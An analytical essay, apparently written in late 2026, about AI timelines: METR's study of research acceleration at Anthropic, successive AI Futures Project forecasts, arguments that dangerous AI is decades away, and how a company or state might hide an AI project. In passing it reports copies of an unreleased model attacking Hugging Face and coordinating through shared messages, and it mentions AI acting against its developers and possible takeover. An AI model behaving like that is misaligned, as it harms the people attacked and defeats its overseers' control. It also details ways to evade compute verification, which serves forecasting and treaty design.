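| Automated coder needs an uplift of 32 | September 2028 |

If Kokotajlo's other estimates are kept the same, the automated coder would arrive as late as the end of 2036 only if the doubling time averaged about 29 months. So even large errors about today's uplift matter less than whether the exponential growth continues, and the authors had less than two years of usable data on that growth. Kokotajlo got similar dates from all three anchors, which is mildly reassuring. But revenue, uplift and time horizons all rose during the same period of rapid improvement in coding agents, so the dates based on them could easily all be wrong in the same direction.

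### How much faster are researchers with AI?

Estimates of today's uplift range from 4% to twelvefold. The lowest come from experiments. In a trial in early 2025, METR found that AI made experienced developers 19% slower. It began a larger trial that August, but more and more developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI. METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and the estimate probably too low, since the developers who declined were likely those AI helped most. It had also cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have changed who volunteered.

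The highest figures come from AI companies' staff. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic staff said on average that AI made them four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked exactly what the question was and how long people spent answering it. METR (2026) also criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report, which it thought provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

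Anthropic also reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) of METR calculated that if a line of code was worth as much as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed. The weak point of the calculation is its assumption about the value of a line, since an AI can write long-winded code, or code that nobody would previously have thought worth writing.

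| Evidence | What it measures | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| METR's second trial | Developers' speed | 1.04 to 1.2 times |
| Kwa's calculation | A researcher's output | Over 2 times |
| Anthropic's April survey | Staff's own productivity | 4 times |
| Anthropic's October polls | Staff's own productivity | 12 times |
| METR's study of Anthropic | Pace at which models improve | About 2 times |

Only the last row directly concerns AI progress. A researcher who can write an experiment in an hour instead of a day may still have to wait a week for chips to run it on.

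### The forecasts before November

At the end of 2025, the AI Futures Project's new model gave later dates than its previous one, mainly because the group now expected partial automation to speed up research less. The group's forecasts then moved earlier again throughout 2026.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Eli Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
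| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

In April, both men lowered their estimates of how long time horizons take to double. Kokotajlo also reduced the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, at 80% success, from three years of human work to one. The AI Futures Project attributed this reduction to "the impressiveness of Opus 4.6". At a doubling time of four months, that judgement accounts for about six months of the change in his forecast, so the change was only partly a response to measurements.

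The forecasters disagree more about how late the automated coder could arrive than their medians suggest. In August, Kokotajlo gave it a 90% chance of arriving by April 2030. Lifland did not reach 90% until October 2070, and their co-author Brendan Halstead reached it in 2050. They were much closer on how early it could arrive, with all three giving at least a 10% chance by June 2027. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as technically feasible.

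### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's study was the first to give outsiders a close look at the feedback that the model is meant to describe. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on staffing, computing power, algorithms and the test scores of unreleased models. METR took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

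Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true speedup were 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The public part of the evidence is the 1.9-fold acceleration on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (METR's 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8).

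That interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because it covers only errors in the models' scores, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how difficulty varies among test questions, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. When METR included other companies' models, it got 1.4, as Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. METR offers two possible reasons for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

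METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model because it includes newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The Indian Express lists three of these models, which finished training between July and October. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) writes that someone who saw only the released models could reasonably attribute the rise to a single jump with Mythos. The unreleased models make a lasting change more likely, but METR relied on Anthropic's records of them and did not test them itself.

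Faster AI progress does not show that AI caused the speedup. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which people could have invented without AI's help. Earlier in 2026, Todd wrote in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos might be strong because of an unusually large increase in training compute that can't be repeated. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain Anthropic's acceleration, which answers part of Todd's objection.

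It is much less sure how much of the acceleration is due to AI. It guesses about 80% as of October 2026, with other causes playing a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. The twelvefold productivity figure comes from informal polls that staff answered with emoji, and METR treats it as very weak evidence.

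### The redacted evidence

In return for access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published report. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including the analysis of what might hold progress back. Readers can therefore check some of the reasoning about benchmark scores, but very little of the case that AI caused the acceleration or that it will continue. METR could say where the redactions mattered, and it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

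Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the work (his statement is reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His reason for secrecy is serious if the acceleration is real, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to tell whether METR interpreted the evidence well. METR's researchers thought much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

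An earlier episode gives some reason to value METR's access, without which nobody outside Anthropic would have known how close the company thought it was to doubling the speed of its research. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was above two, according to Brinsa. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR judged that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

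### From a doubling to 2027

Lifland and his colleagues published their update five days after METR's report. They first separated AI's contribution from the rest. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, the increase is 0.9, and AI's 80% share of that is 0.72, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. With METR's figure of 1.4 for all developers, the same calculation gives only about 1.3. That is at the top of the range Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected for this year, which was 1.15 to 1.3 according to thezvi.

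Lifland and colleagues stress that a pace of 1.7 requires researchers to be much more than 1.7 times as productive. Suppose half of the growth in effective compute normally comes from more chips and half from better algorithms. AI does little yet to speed up the growth in chips, so algorithms would have to improve 2.4 times as fast to reach that pace. If progress in algorithms rises only with the square root of research labour, because experiments also need chips, that labour would have to be nearly six times as productive as before. These proportions are illustrative, but they show how a seemingly modest acceleration could be consistent with the large gains that Anthropic's staff report.

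The authors then estimated when AI would become a superhuman researcher.

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
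| AI Futures Model, keeping only simulations with a pace of 1.7 in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The first four methods are cautious in that they do not allow for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work. All three people who made the earlier forecasts now think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They and their co-authors give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks will arrive before 2028.

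The similarity of these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because nearly all of them rely on data from Anthropic. If Anthropic's recent progress was unusually fast for some temporary reason, most of the methods will be wrong for that same reason. The third method relies on a graph that Anthropic published in September, showing that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work.

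The last method has a more specific problem, which is that it treats a very uncertain estimate as a fact. Even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. The method keeps only the simulations in which it did, and so discards more than 96% of them. Someone who trusted the model would have changed their estimate less. If METR's findings were five times as likely if the pace had reached 1.7 as if it had not, a 4% chance should have risen to about 17%.

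The authors took the surprise as evidence that the model was wrong, which is reasonable given how unexpected the result was. They say many other observations influenced them too. But when they published, they had not worked out how the model was wrong. When they also required a pace of 1.2 in May, the model gave later dates, so the February date is sensitive to what was happening only six months before. "2027" is best understood as their considered judgement, informed by several rough extrapolations.

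### Will the acceleration continue?

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it still found no sustained doubling of its progress caused by AI. METR's doubling includes everything that has made Anthropic faster, and AI accounts for a factor of about 1.7. That is quite close to Anthropic's own estimate in September, which thezvi reports as at least 1.5.

The difference matters mostly for Anthropic's safety policy, which requires further precautions if the acceleration is large enough. After reading the study, Cotra, now at METR, thought that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

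Ramez Naam's objection that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real work has some force here. METR's figure of 1.9 comes from tests with checkable answers, and METR says it may overstate progress for that reason. However, Naam's evidence, such as the failure rate of OpenAI's agents, is about how far AI can work alone, and METR heard that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. An assistant that fails half the time can still save a researcher many hours if its failures are quick to spot. Naam's objection is therefore a better argument against expecting a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 than against expecting a doubled pace in 2026.

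Research taste may be the most important uncertainty. In a typical retained simulation, AI's taste already matched that of a median researcher at an AI company in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with METR's experience, where staff found none of the new tests that models designed for them useful. But one exercise can't settle this, and the unreleased models may be better. If taste lags well behind coding, companies could automate nearly all their programming and still depend on people to decide what to try.

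METR looked for other bottlenecks at Anthropic and saw no shortage of ideas, data or computing power that would stop progress within twelve months. This is probably the most worrying finding in the report. It is also one of the least certain, because METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic has kept the details from the public.

Paul Christiano, who once led research on aligning language models at OpenAI, is at least as alarmed as the AI Futures Project. According to a summary by thezvi, he said in November that AI was on course for very rapid progress and that an AI takeover was possible within 6 to 12 months. He called for a pause until alignment and security are much better. The summary does not include a probability for the takeover.

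Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project's update was in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under", and would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks people who changed their minds because of METR's report should have done so months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying much the same about themselves. But what a company says about its own progress shortly before selling shares to the public is weaker evidence than an outsider's study of its records, even if that study is heavily redacted.

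These forecasts matter even to a sceptic who doesn't accept the 2027 date. Suppose they amount to a 60% chance that a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027. A sceptic who wants to keep the chance of arrival within a decade below 5% can give that view a weight of at most one in twelve, and even that leaves no room for arrival between 2028 and 2036. To dismiss the forecasts that firmly, the sceptic needs a positive reason to think that something will stop the feedback for years, and showing that the evidence from Anthropic is uncertain doesn't provide one.

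## Arguments that dangerous AI is decades away

People who expect dangerous AI to take decades argue that ambitious research usually takes a long time, that today's AI may lack something essential, that the growth in computing power cannot last, and that new technology spreads slowly. Each is a respectable argument for a late median forecast, but a much weaker one for the claim that nothing dangerous will arrive within ten years.

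### Base rates

The simplest argument uses no information about how AI works. Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956 and haven't succeeded, so they probably won't succeed next year. Davidson (2021) made this argument precise in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy. He imagined someone who had been isolated since 1956 and received only annual updates on how much effort had gone into AI and whether it had produced AGI.

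He started from a rule that Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow. Under this rule, each year is a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and every chance from 0 to 100% is assumed to be equally likely before the first trial. After *n* failures, the next trial's chance of success is 1/(*n* + 2).

By the end of 2026 there will have been 70 failures, so the chance for 2027 is 1/72. The chance of continued failure over several years is 71/72 × 72/73 × 73/74 and so on. Nearly everything cancels, and the chance of success within *m* years is

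*m*/(71 + *m*).

Laplace's rule gives a 12% chance within 10 years, 22% within 20 and 30% within 30. The chance reaches 50% only in 2097. The rule therefore supports a very long timeline, but it still leaves about one chance in eight for the next decade.

Davidson thinks the rule is too optimistic, because it implies that the researchers at Dartmouth should have given themselves a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within ten years. He replaced the 50% with a much smaller first-year chance, 1/*N*, which changes the formula to *m*/(*N* + 69 + *m*). He favoured values between 1/1,000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

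| Chance of success in the first year | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 12% | 22% | 30% |
| 1/100 | 6% | 11% | 15% |
| 1/300 | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 1/1,000 | 1% | 2% | 3% |

A 3% chance within ten years is low enough to support a lower bound on when AGI will arrive, but the 70 years of failure contribute little to that figure. Setting the first-year chance at 1/300 means assuming, before anyone had tried, that AGI had an even chance of taking more than 299 years. Davidson says that a figure below about 5% has to come mainly from such an initial expectation.

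He based his range on how long other ambitious projects had taken, though he calls all these comparisons fairly weak. One used 11 major scientific and technological efforts, with a median completion time of 75 years. AI research will be 75 years old in 2031. Setting *N* to match that median would give a 6% chance within the next ten years.

Growth in computing power may also be a better thing to count than calendar years. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as a trial, so a period of rapid growth contains many more trials than a slow one. By his figures, nearly 18 tenfold increases separate a dollar's worth of computing in 1956 from the training of GPT-3 in 2020, and GPT-4 brought the total to between 19 and 20. Hastings-Woodhouse, in *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI*, reports Epoch AI's estimate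 that by 2030 a company could train a model with 10,000 times as much computing power as GPT-4. That would add four more tenfold increases in about seven years.

If each tenfold increase counts as one trial, Laplace's rule gives a 16% chance that one of those four succeeds. If each year counts as one trial, it gives 9% for the same seven years. Davidson's more careful versions vary even more depending on what he counts. His central estimate for AGI by 2036 was 4% when he counted years, 8% when he counted researchers' work and 15% when he counted computing power. He settled on 8% overall, and other assumptions he found plausible gave from 1% to 18%.

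The semi-informative priors method shows how much a long record of failure should count. One reader of *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a summary that Epoch AI published in 2022, called it useless because AGI has no clear-cut "first trial" to which anyone could assign a sensible probability, but that seems too harsh. The method's main limitation is that it leaves out what AI can do. Davidson warned in 2021 that this made his near-term figures too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI.

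The evidence from 2026 supports a higher probability than the base rate. If that evidence is ten times as likely in a world where AGI arrives within a decade as in one where it does not, it raises a 3% chance to more than 20%. A base rate is a reasonable starting point, but relying on it alone ignores most of what people have learned about AI since 2021.

### Abilities that today's AI may lack

Many sceptics think current methods cannot produce human-level AI however much computing power companies use. The most prominent is Yann LeCun, whose early work on neural networks helped make today's AI possible. He says large language models do not understand the physical world. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) describes his alternative, a design called JEPA. A language model mostly learns to predict the next word, whereas JEPA is meant to build an internal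 picture of its surroundings and anticipate how they will change.

LeCun supports this by calculating that a four-year-old who cannot yet read has taken in more data than a language model trained on much of the internet. Kiến Thức's *bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh ngang con người*, a Vietnamese report, sets out the comparison. A typical model trains on about 20 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each, or 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes of visual information a second, or roughly 100 terabytes in total.

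The comparison suggests that text leaves out a great deal, but it doesn't show that a machine needs what is missing. Most of what a child sees each second is the same as what they saw the second before, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn. Children who are blind from birth also grow up intelligent without any of those 100 terabytes.

LeCun's argument fits robotics better. Hastings-Woodhouse cites Hans Moravec's 1988 observation that it is easier to make computers play checkers at an expert level than to give them the perception and movement of a one-year-old. Moravec's explanation was that movement had been evolving for far longer than abstract reasoning. If so, AI may have mastered the easier half of human ability first. That would be a good reason to expect a long wait for robots that can do any manual job. It would not be much reassurance about hacking,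 which involves no manual work.

In Xataka's *El gran baño de realidad de Yann LeCun*, LeCun also describes a language model as a system with a gigantic memory that retrieves answers and does not invent new solutions. This part of his argument now looks wrong. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of open mathematical problems, and it couldn't have retrieved the answers because nobody had written them down. Mathematicians have yet to check some of the most important results.

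LeCun could reply that the systems that did this are no longer pure language models, since developers also train them by trial and error and give them software tools. That may be true, but it makes his conclusion less reassuring, because companies don't have to start again with a different design if they can keep adding what a language model lacks. LeCun also has a commercial interest in the answer. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he left Meta to build world models at his own company, AMI Labs.

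The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise unreliably to situations unlike their training, and that they need to be combined with explicit, rule-based reasoning. They are still unreliable in 2026, as the frequent failures of OpenAI's agents at research tasks show. But some of the best recent systems already combine a neural network with rule-based tools, for example when a model writes a program to do a calculation or uses software to check a proof. If Marcus is right about the remedy, developing it may not take decades.

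Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who later led Tesla's work on self-driving cars, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought AI agents could not yet use computers well enough or remember what people taught them. He had also learned from self-driving that each further "nine" of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99%, takes about as much work as the one before. The length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time has grown slowly, roughly as he would predict.

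Karpathy's point about memory also has some support, since METR compares AI's performance to that of a newcomer who doesn't know the project. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face partly got around the memory problem by leaving one another tens of thousands of messages and files. An AI may not need to learn as people do if it can take good notes. Karpathy's decade is also only an estimate, and the remaining work could take less time or more.

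The alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argues more generally that AGI probably requires several more deep ideas about intelligence, comparable to gradient descent, the method by which neural networks learn. Such ideas come from a small number of original thinkers and often build on one another, so hiring thousands of people to refine existing methods speeds them up very little. He also argues that the lack of an obvious obstacle doesn't show that AGI is close, just as failing to notice a reason for a bridge to fall doesn't show that it will stay up.

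He also warns against judging models as we would judge people. A person who can talk fluently about an advanced branch of mathematics almost certainly understands it well enough to use it in new situations. A model's fluency is weaker evidence of understanding, because developers train models to do well at tasks that are short, easy to mark and plentiful in the data.

The results from 2026 fit this argument only partly. In METR's November tests, models struggled with the tasks that required judgement, which are hard to mark automatically. Benson-Tilsen would also expect models to do best at mathematics, because proofs are easy to check. But he thought models could not reshape their concepts as people do, and it is hard to see how they could solve so many open problems without doing something similar.

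In 2023, Benson-Tilsen put the chance of AGI in the next 10 to 15 years at 3–10%, with a median of around 2075. Someone who thinks essential ideas are missing can still allow for early arrival, because nobody knows how many are missing or how soon someone will think of them.

### Limits on growth

AI progress has depended on growth in computing power that cannot continue indefinitely. Hastings-Woodhouse writes that companies could build a $1 trillion computing cluster by about 2030, but this is probably close to the most the American economy could sustain. A trillion dollars is roughly 3% of what the United States produces in a year, so a cluster costing ten times as much would take about a third. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, even when the money is available.

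Training data may also run out. Xataka reports that Epoch estimates the internet contains about 300 trillion tokens of good public text, and that LeCun puts the amount used to train a typical large model at 30 trillion. That leaves room for one more tenfold increase, and Epoch expects developers to reach the limit between 2026 and 2032. The shortage matters less where a model can practise on problems with checkable answers, because each attempt produces new data, but it could matter more for skills such as judgement, which are harder to check.

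Investors might lose patience before AI development reaches any physical limit. *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026) reports that LeCun warned in June that AI companies faced a "big bubble explosion" unless they raised their prices. He was raising $1 billion for his own company at the time. OpenAI's and Anthropic's rapid revenue growth shows strong demand, but not that the companies can make a profit.

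Toby Ord and Ege Erdil both expect such limits to slow progress. Ord argues that some recent gains came from expanding the training of models by trial and error. This training used little computing power at first, so companies could expand it many times over without adding much to the total cost. Once it accounts for a large share of that cost, expanding it further is as expensive as any other kind of expansion.

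Erdil points out that AI gained its major abilities while computing power grew by many orders of magnitude. He thinks AI still lacks several abilities needed to automate remote work, and that computing power can grow by only a few more orders of magnitude before AI spending becomes a large part of the world economy. This helps explain his median estimate of 2045.

If AGI has not arrived by about 2030, these limits would lower the chance of it arriving in any given year after that. Suppose each tenfold increase in computing power has a 5% chance of being enough for AGI, which is close to what Laplace's rule gives after about 20 failures. A 10,000-fold rise in seven years is 0.57 tenfold increases a year. Once spending stops growing, computing power can grow only as fast as chips get cheaper. Davidson expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in 16 years, which is 0.125 tenfold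 increases a year.

| Period | Tenfold increases per year | Annual hazard | Chance of arrival during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2030 | 0.57 | 2.9% | 11% |
| 2031–2040 | 0.125 | 0.6% | 6% |

The 5% is only an illustration, but the general result does not depend on it. Computing power grows more in the four years before the limit than in the ten years after it, so AGI is more likely to arrive in those four years. If AGI has not arrived by 2031, we should therefore expect a longer wait from then than we do today.

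This makes the argument a poor basis for claiming that dangerous AI is at least decades away. It supports a long tail of late dates, but it also implies that arrival is unusually likely in the next few years. In this example, the chance of arrival by the end of 2036 is 14%.

In reality, the hazard might not fall as sharply, because better algorithms can make up for a shortage of chips, and AI may soon do much of the work of finding better algorithms. But Hastings-Woodhouse mentions a study that found the biggest past advances in algorithms depended on large increases in computing power. If that remains true, a shortage of chips would slow automated researchers as well as human ones.

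### Slow spread through the economy

Even a very capable AI might take decades to change the economy. Factory owners needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because they had to redesign their factories to suit the motors. Jobs are also harder to hand over to AI than test questions. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that a language model can write an excellent email but will struggle to follow up on a conversation it knows nothing about.

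She extends this point to science. Besides thinking, researchers run experiments, collect evidence and manage teams, so a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might make discoveries much more slowly than the phrase suggests. People have often made the same discovery independently at about the same time, as Newton and Leibniz did with calculus. Discoveries may therefore depend more on what a society already knows and wants than on individual brilliance. If so, AI might transform science only after it has taken over a wide range of more ordinary work.

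This is a strong argument for some milestones. If "transformative AI" means AI that has already replaced most workers or doubled the pace of technological progress, it cannot arrive until companies reorganise, governments change their rules, and someone builds the laboratories and robots. A person could reasonably be very confident that this will take more than ten years.

AI can become dangerous long before it is widely adopted. A criminal with a capable hacking model does not have to wait for hospitals and banks to adopt AI. Slow adoption could increase the danger for a time if attackers adopt AI more quickly than their targets, because defences such as better encryption are no use until organisations install them.

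Loss of control does not require widespread adoption either. AI companies use their newest models internally, often months before the public can, and they use them for research to develop more capable ones. If a model began acting against its developers inside such a company, slow adoption by other businesses would do little to reduce the danger.

### Can any argument rule out the next ten years?

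In a speech in September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, dismissed the hope of getting useful energy from atoms as "moonshine". Leo Szilard, a physicist living in London, read a newspaper report of the speech and soon afterwards thought of a way it might work. If a neutron could split an atom and release two more neutrons, each of those could split another atom, and the reaction would keep itself going.

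Rutherford was right about the methods he knew. Physicists split atoms by bombarding them with particles, which took far more energy than it released. But he mistakenly treated the limits of those methods as limits on what anyone could do. Arguments from missing abilities run the same risk, because someone may think of a method the sceptic hasn't considered, or may already have described it in a paper few people have read.

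The first reactor ran in December 1942, about nine years after Szilard's idea, and the first atomic bomb exploded in 1945. Someone in 1933 who predicted that both were at least a decade away would have been right about the bomb and wrong about the reactor by less than a year, but would not have known enough to be so confident about either.

*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) argues that even the people who make a breakthrough often fail to see it coming. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later he built the first reactor.

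These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because people remember the sceptics who were proved wrong. Engineers have promised practical fusion power for decades, and the sceptics have been right so far. Yudkowsky accepts that people also said flight was fifty years away when it was. He argues that not seeing how to do something feels the same whether it is fifty years away or two, so the feeling is almost no evidence about the date.

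He gives two further reasons to distrust confident long timelines. Most people judge how far away dangerous AI is by what they know themselves, but its arrival depends on what the best-informed team knows. Researchers also tend to judge how hard a problem is by today's tools, which can improve quickly. He estimates that a graduate student in 2017 could do in a week almost anything the whole field could do with neural networks five years earlier.

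At a conference where several famous researchers had agreed that AGI was very far off, Yudkowsky asked them to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers. One was sure that AI would not reach 80% or 90% on Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50% and 60%, and a few months later someone reached about 70%.

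The prediction held, but by a much smaller margin than the researcher probably expected. Yudkowsky's question is still a fair test of a lower-bound claim, because anyone who knows what AI will be unable to do after ten more years of research should easily be able to say what it will be unable to do after two. The recent record of short-term predictions about mathematics and hacking is discouraging.

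Some people say they will start worrying once they see a clear sign that AGI is close. Yudkowsky thinks no such sign will come. He cites a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with only 10% of those sitting with two actors who ignored it. He argues that a fire alarm works mainly by letting people know they can leave without looking foolish. He expects every sign of AGI to be more like the smoke, open to an innocent explanation.

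Grace (2021), who leads AI Impacts, agrees with much of this but thinks that even fires rarely have fire alarms in Yudkowsky's sense. She describes a repeat of the experiment in which a real alarm also rang, and the person surrounded by calm actors still stayed in the room. She thinks people come to take a danger seriously gradually, as evidence builds up and a few people risk embarrassment by speaking early, which makes it easier for others to follow. Social pressure slows this process but doesn't stop it.

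Events in 2026 partly support both of them. Concern has grown gradually, as Grace would expect, and Paul Christiano and many other researchers now openly want AI development to slow down or pause. But no single event has settled the matter. On 1 October, months after the attack on Hugging Face, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about human extinction (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

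LeCun may be right about extinction, but to justify ruling out dangerous AI for a decade, he would need to know which abilities AI still lacks, that nobody can do serious harm using AI without them, and that each will take years to develop. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone will know this much about AGI until they have nearly built it.

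## Could a secret project build it, now or decades later?

Whoever builds dangerous AI first may be able to choose when to tell everyone else. People who judge by public announcements could then believe it is years away when it already exists. Secrecy also threatens any attempt to delay AI by agreement, since a halt achieves little if one party can continue in secret.

A company that keeps its most capable model to itself already has the chips and power it needs, and only has to stay quiet. A state hiding a programme from its rivals has to conceal something the size of a large factory. A small group that broke a halt on AI development decades after it began would have few resources, but it might not need many if better algorithms and cheaper chips had made dangerous AI easier to build.

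### A company that stays quiet

Outsiders can see an AI company's data centres but not what is running inside them. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Daniel Kokotajlo guesses that a new capability usually exists for three to nine months before the public hears about it. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim quotes a commentator who says Anthropic was using Mythos internally about a month before the US government knew about it.

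If AI's time horizon doubles every four months, public information that is three months old understates it by a factor of 1.7, and information that is nine months old understates it by a factor of 4.8. This delay hardly affects a forecast measured in decades. It matters much more once AI can automate research, because the most dangerous period might then last only a year or so, and the public could miss most of it.

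Kokotajlo expects a company's leaders to keep AGI secret for longer than they do today's models. He defines AGI as AI that matches the best human at every cognitive task. The leaders would fear a public backlash, faster competition and a government order to stop. They would also need fewer people, since AI would be doing much of the research. He thinks only a few dozen people would be responsible for judging whether the AI was trustworthy. He also expects the company to tell the White House, because a president who already knows the secret is likely to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

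A resignation, a leak or an accident could still expose the project. The public learned about one of OpenAI's unreleased models because copies of it attacked Hugging Face. A company that hides its best model also gives up the revenue from selling it, which becomes harder to justify to investors over time. Kokotajlo grants that secrecy might also fail if AGI has to learn from millions of conversations with customers. None of this would reliably expose a secret within six months, so this kind of project is the easiest to hide, though probably not for many years.

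### A state programme hidden from its rivals

A state trying to build dangerous AI in secret would need a lot of computing power. As of September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second during training, about 40% of its theoretical maximum. At that rate, 100,000 H100s would take just under five months to repeat the run.

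*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, use a higher estimate of 150 to 200 megawatts, partly because a secret project might use newer chips that need more power.

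A state could generate that much power without connecting to the public grid, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce a similar amount. About 500 data centres worldwide already have a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, so heavy power use alone would not reveal a secret project. Each year, chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt as the year before. If that continued, a project that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 12 in five years and just over 1 in ten.

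Enough chips for a secret project may already be missing. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Investigators could probably trace all but roughly a million of the rest. If those million were all H100s in one place, they could repeat the 5 × 10²⁶ run in about two weeks. But they probably belong to many different owners, so a million is only an upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

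Smuggling shows that large numbers of chips can go missing. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. These numbers are very uncertain because they are extrapolated from known cases.

The state then has to assemble the chips somewhere without attracting attention. Teague and colleagues studied the seabed, which some people have suggested as a hiding place. Power and cooling would be manageable there, but repairs would be a serious problem. When Meta trained one of its Llama 3 models on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a cluster of 100,000 chips would have one about every half hour. Many common faults require someone to unplug a connector or clean a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule.

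Teague and colleagues therefore think a state would be more likely to build underground or inside what looks like an ordinary industrial site. They also found that a running underwater cluster would rarely warm the surface enough for anyone to notice, and that even if microphones picked up its noise, the source would be hard to identify. Rivals would have the best chance of discovering it during construction and maintenance, when satellites can watch the shipyards and the few ships able to lay power cables. If they missed the construction, they might have few opportunities afterwards.

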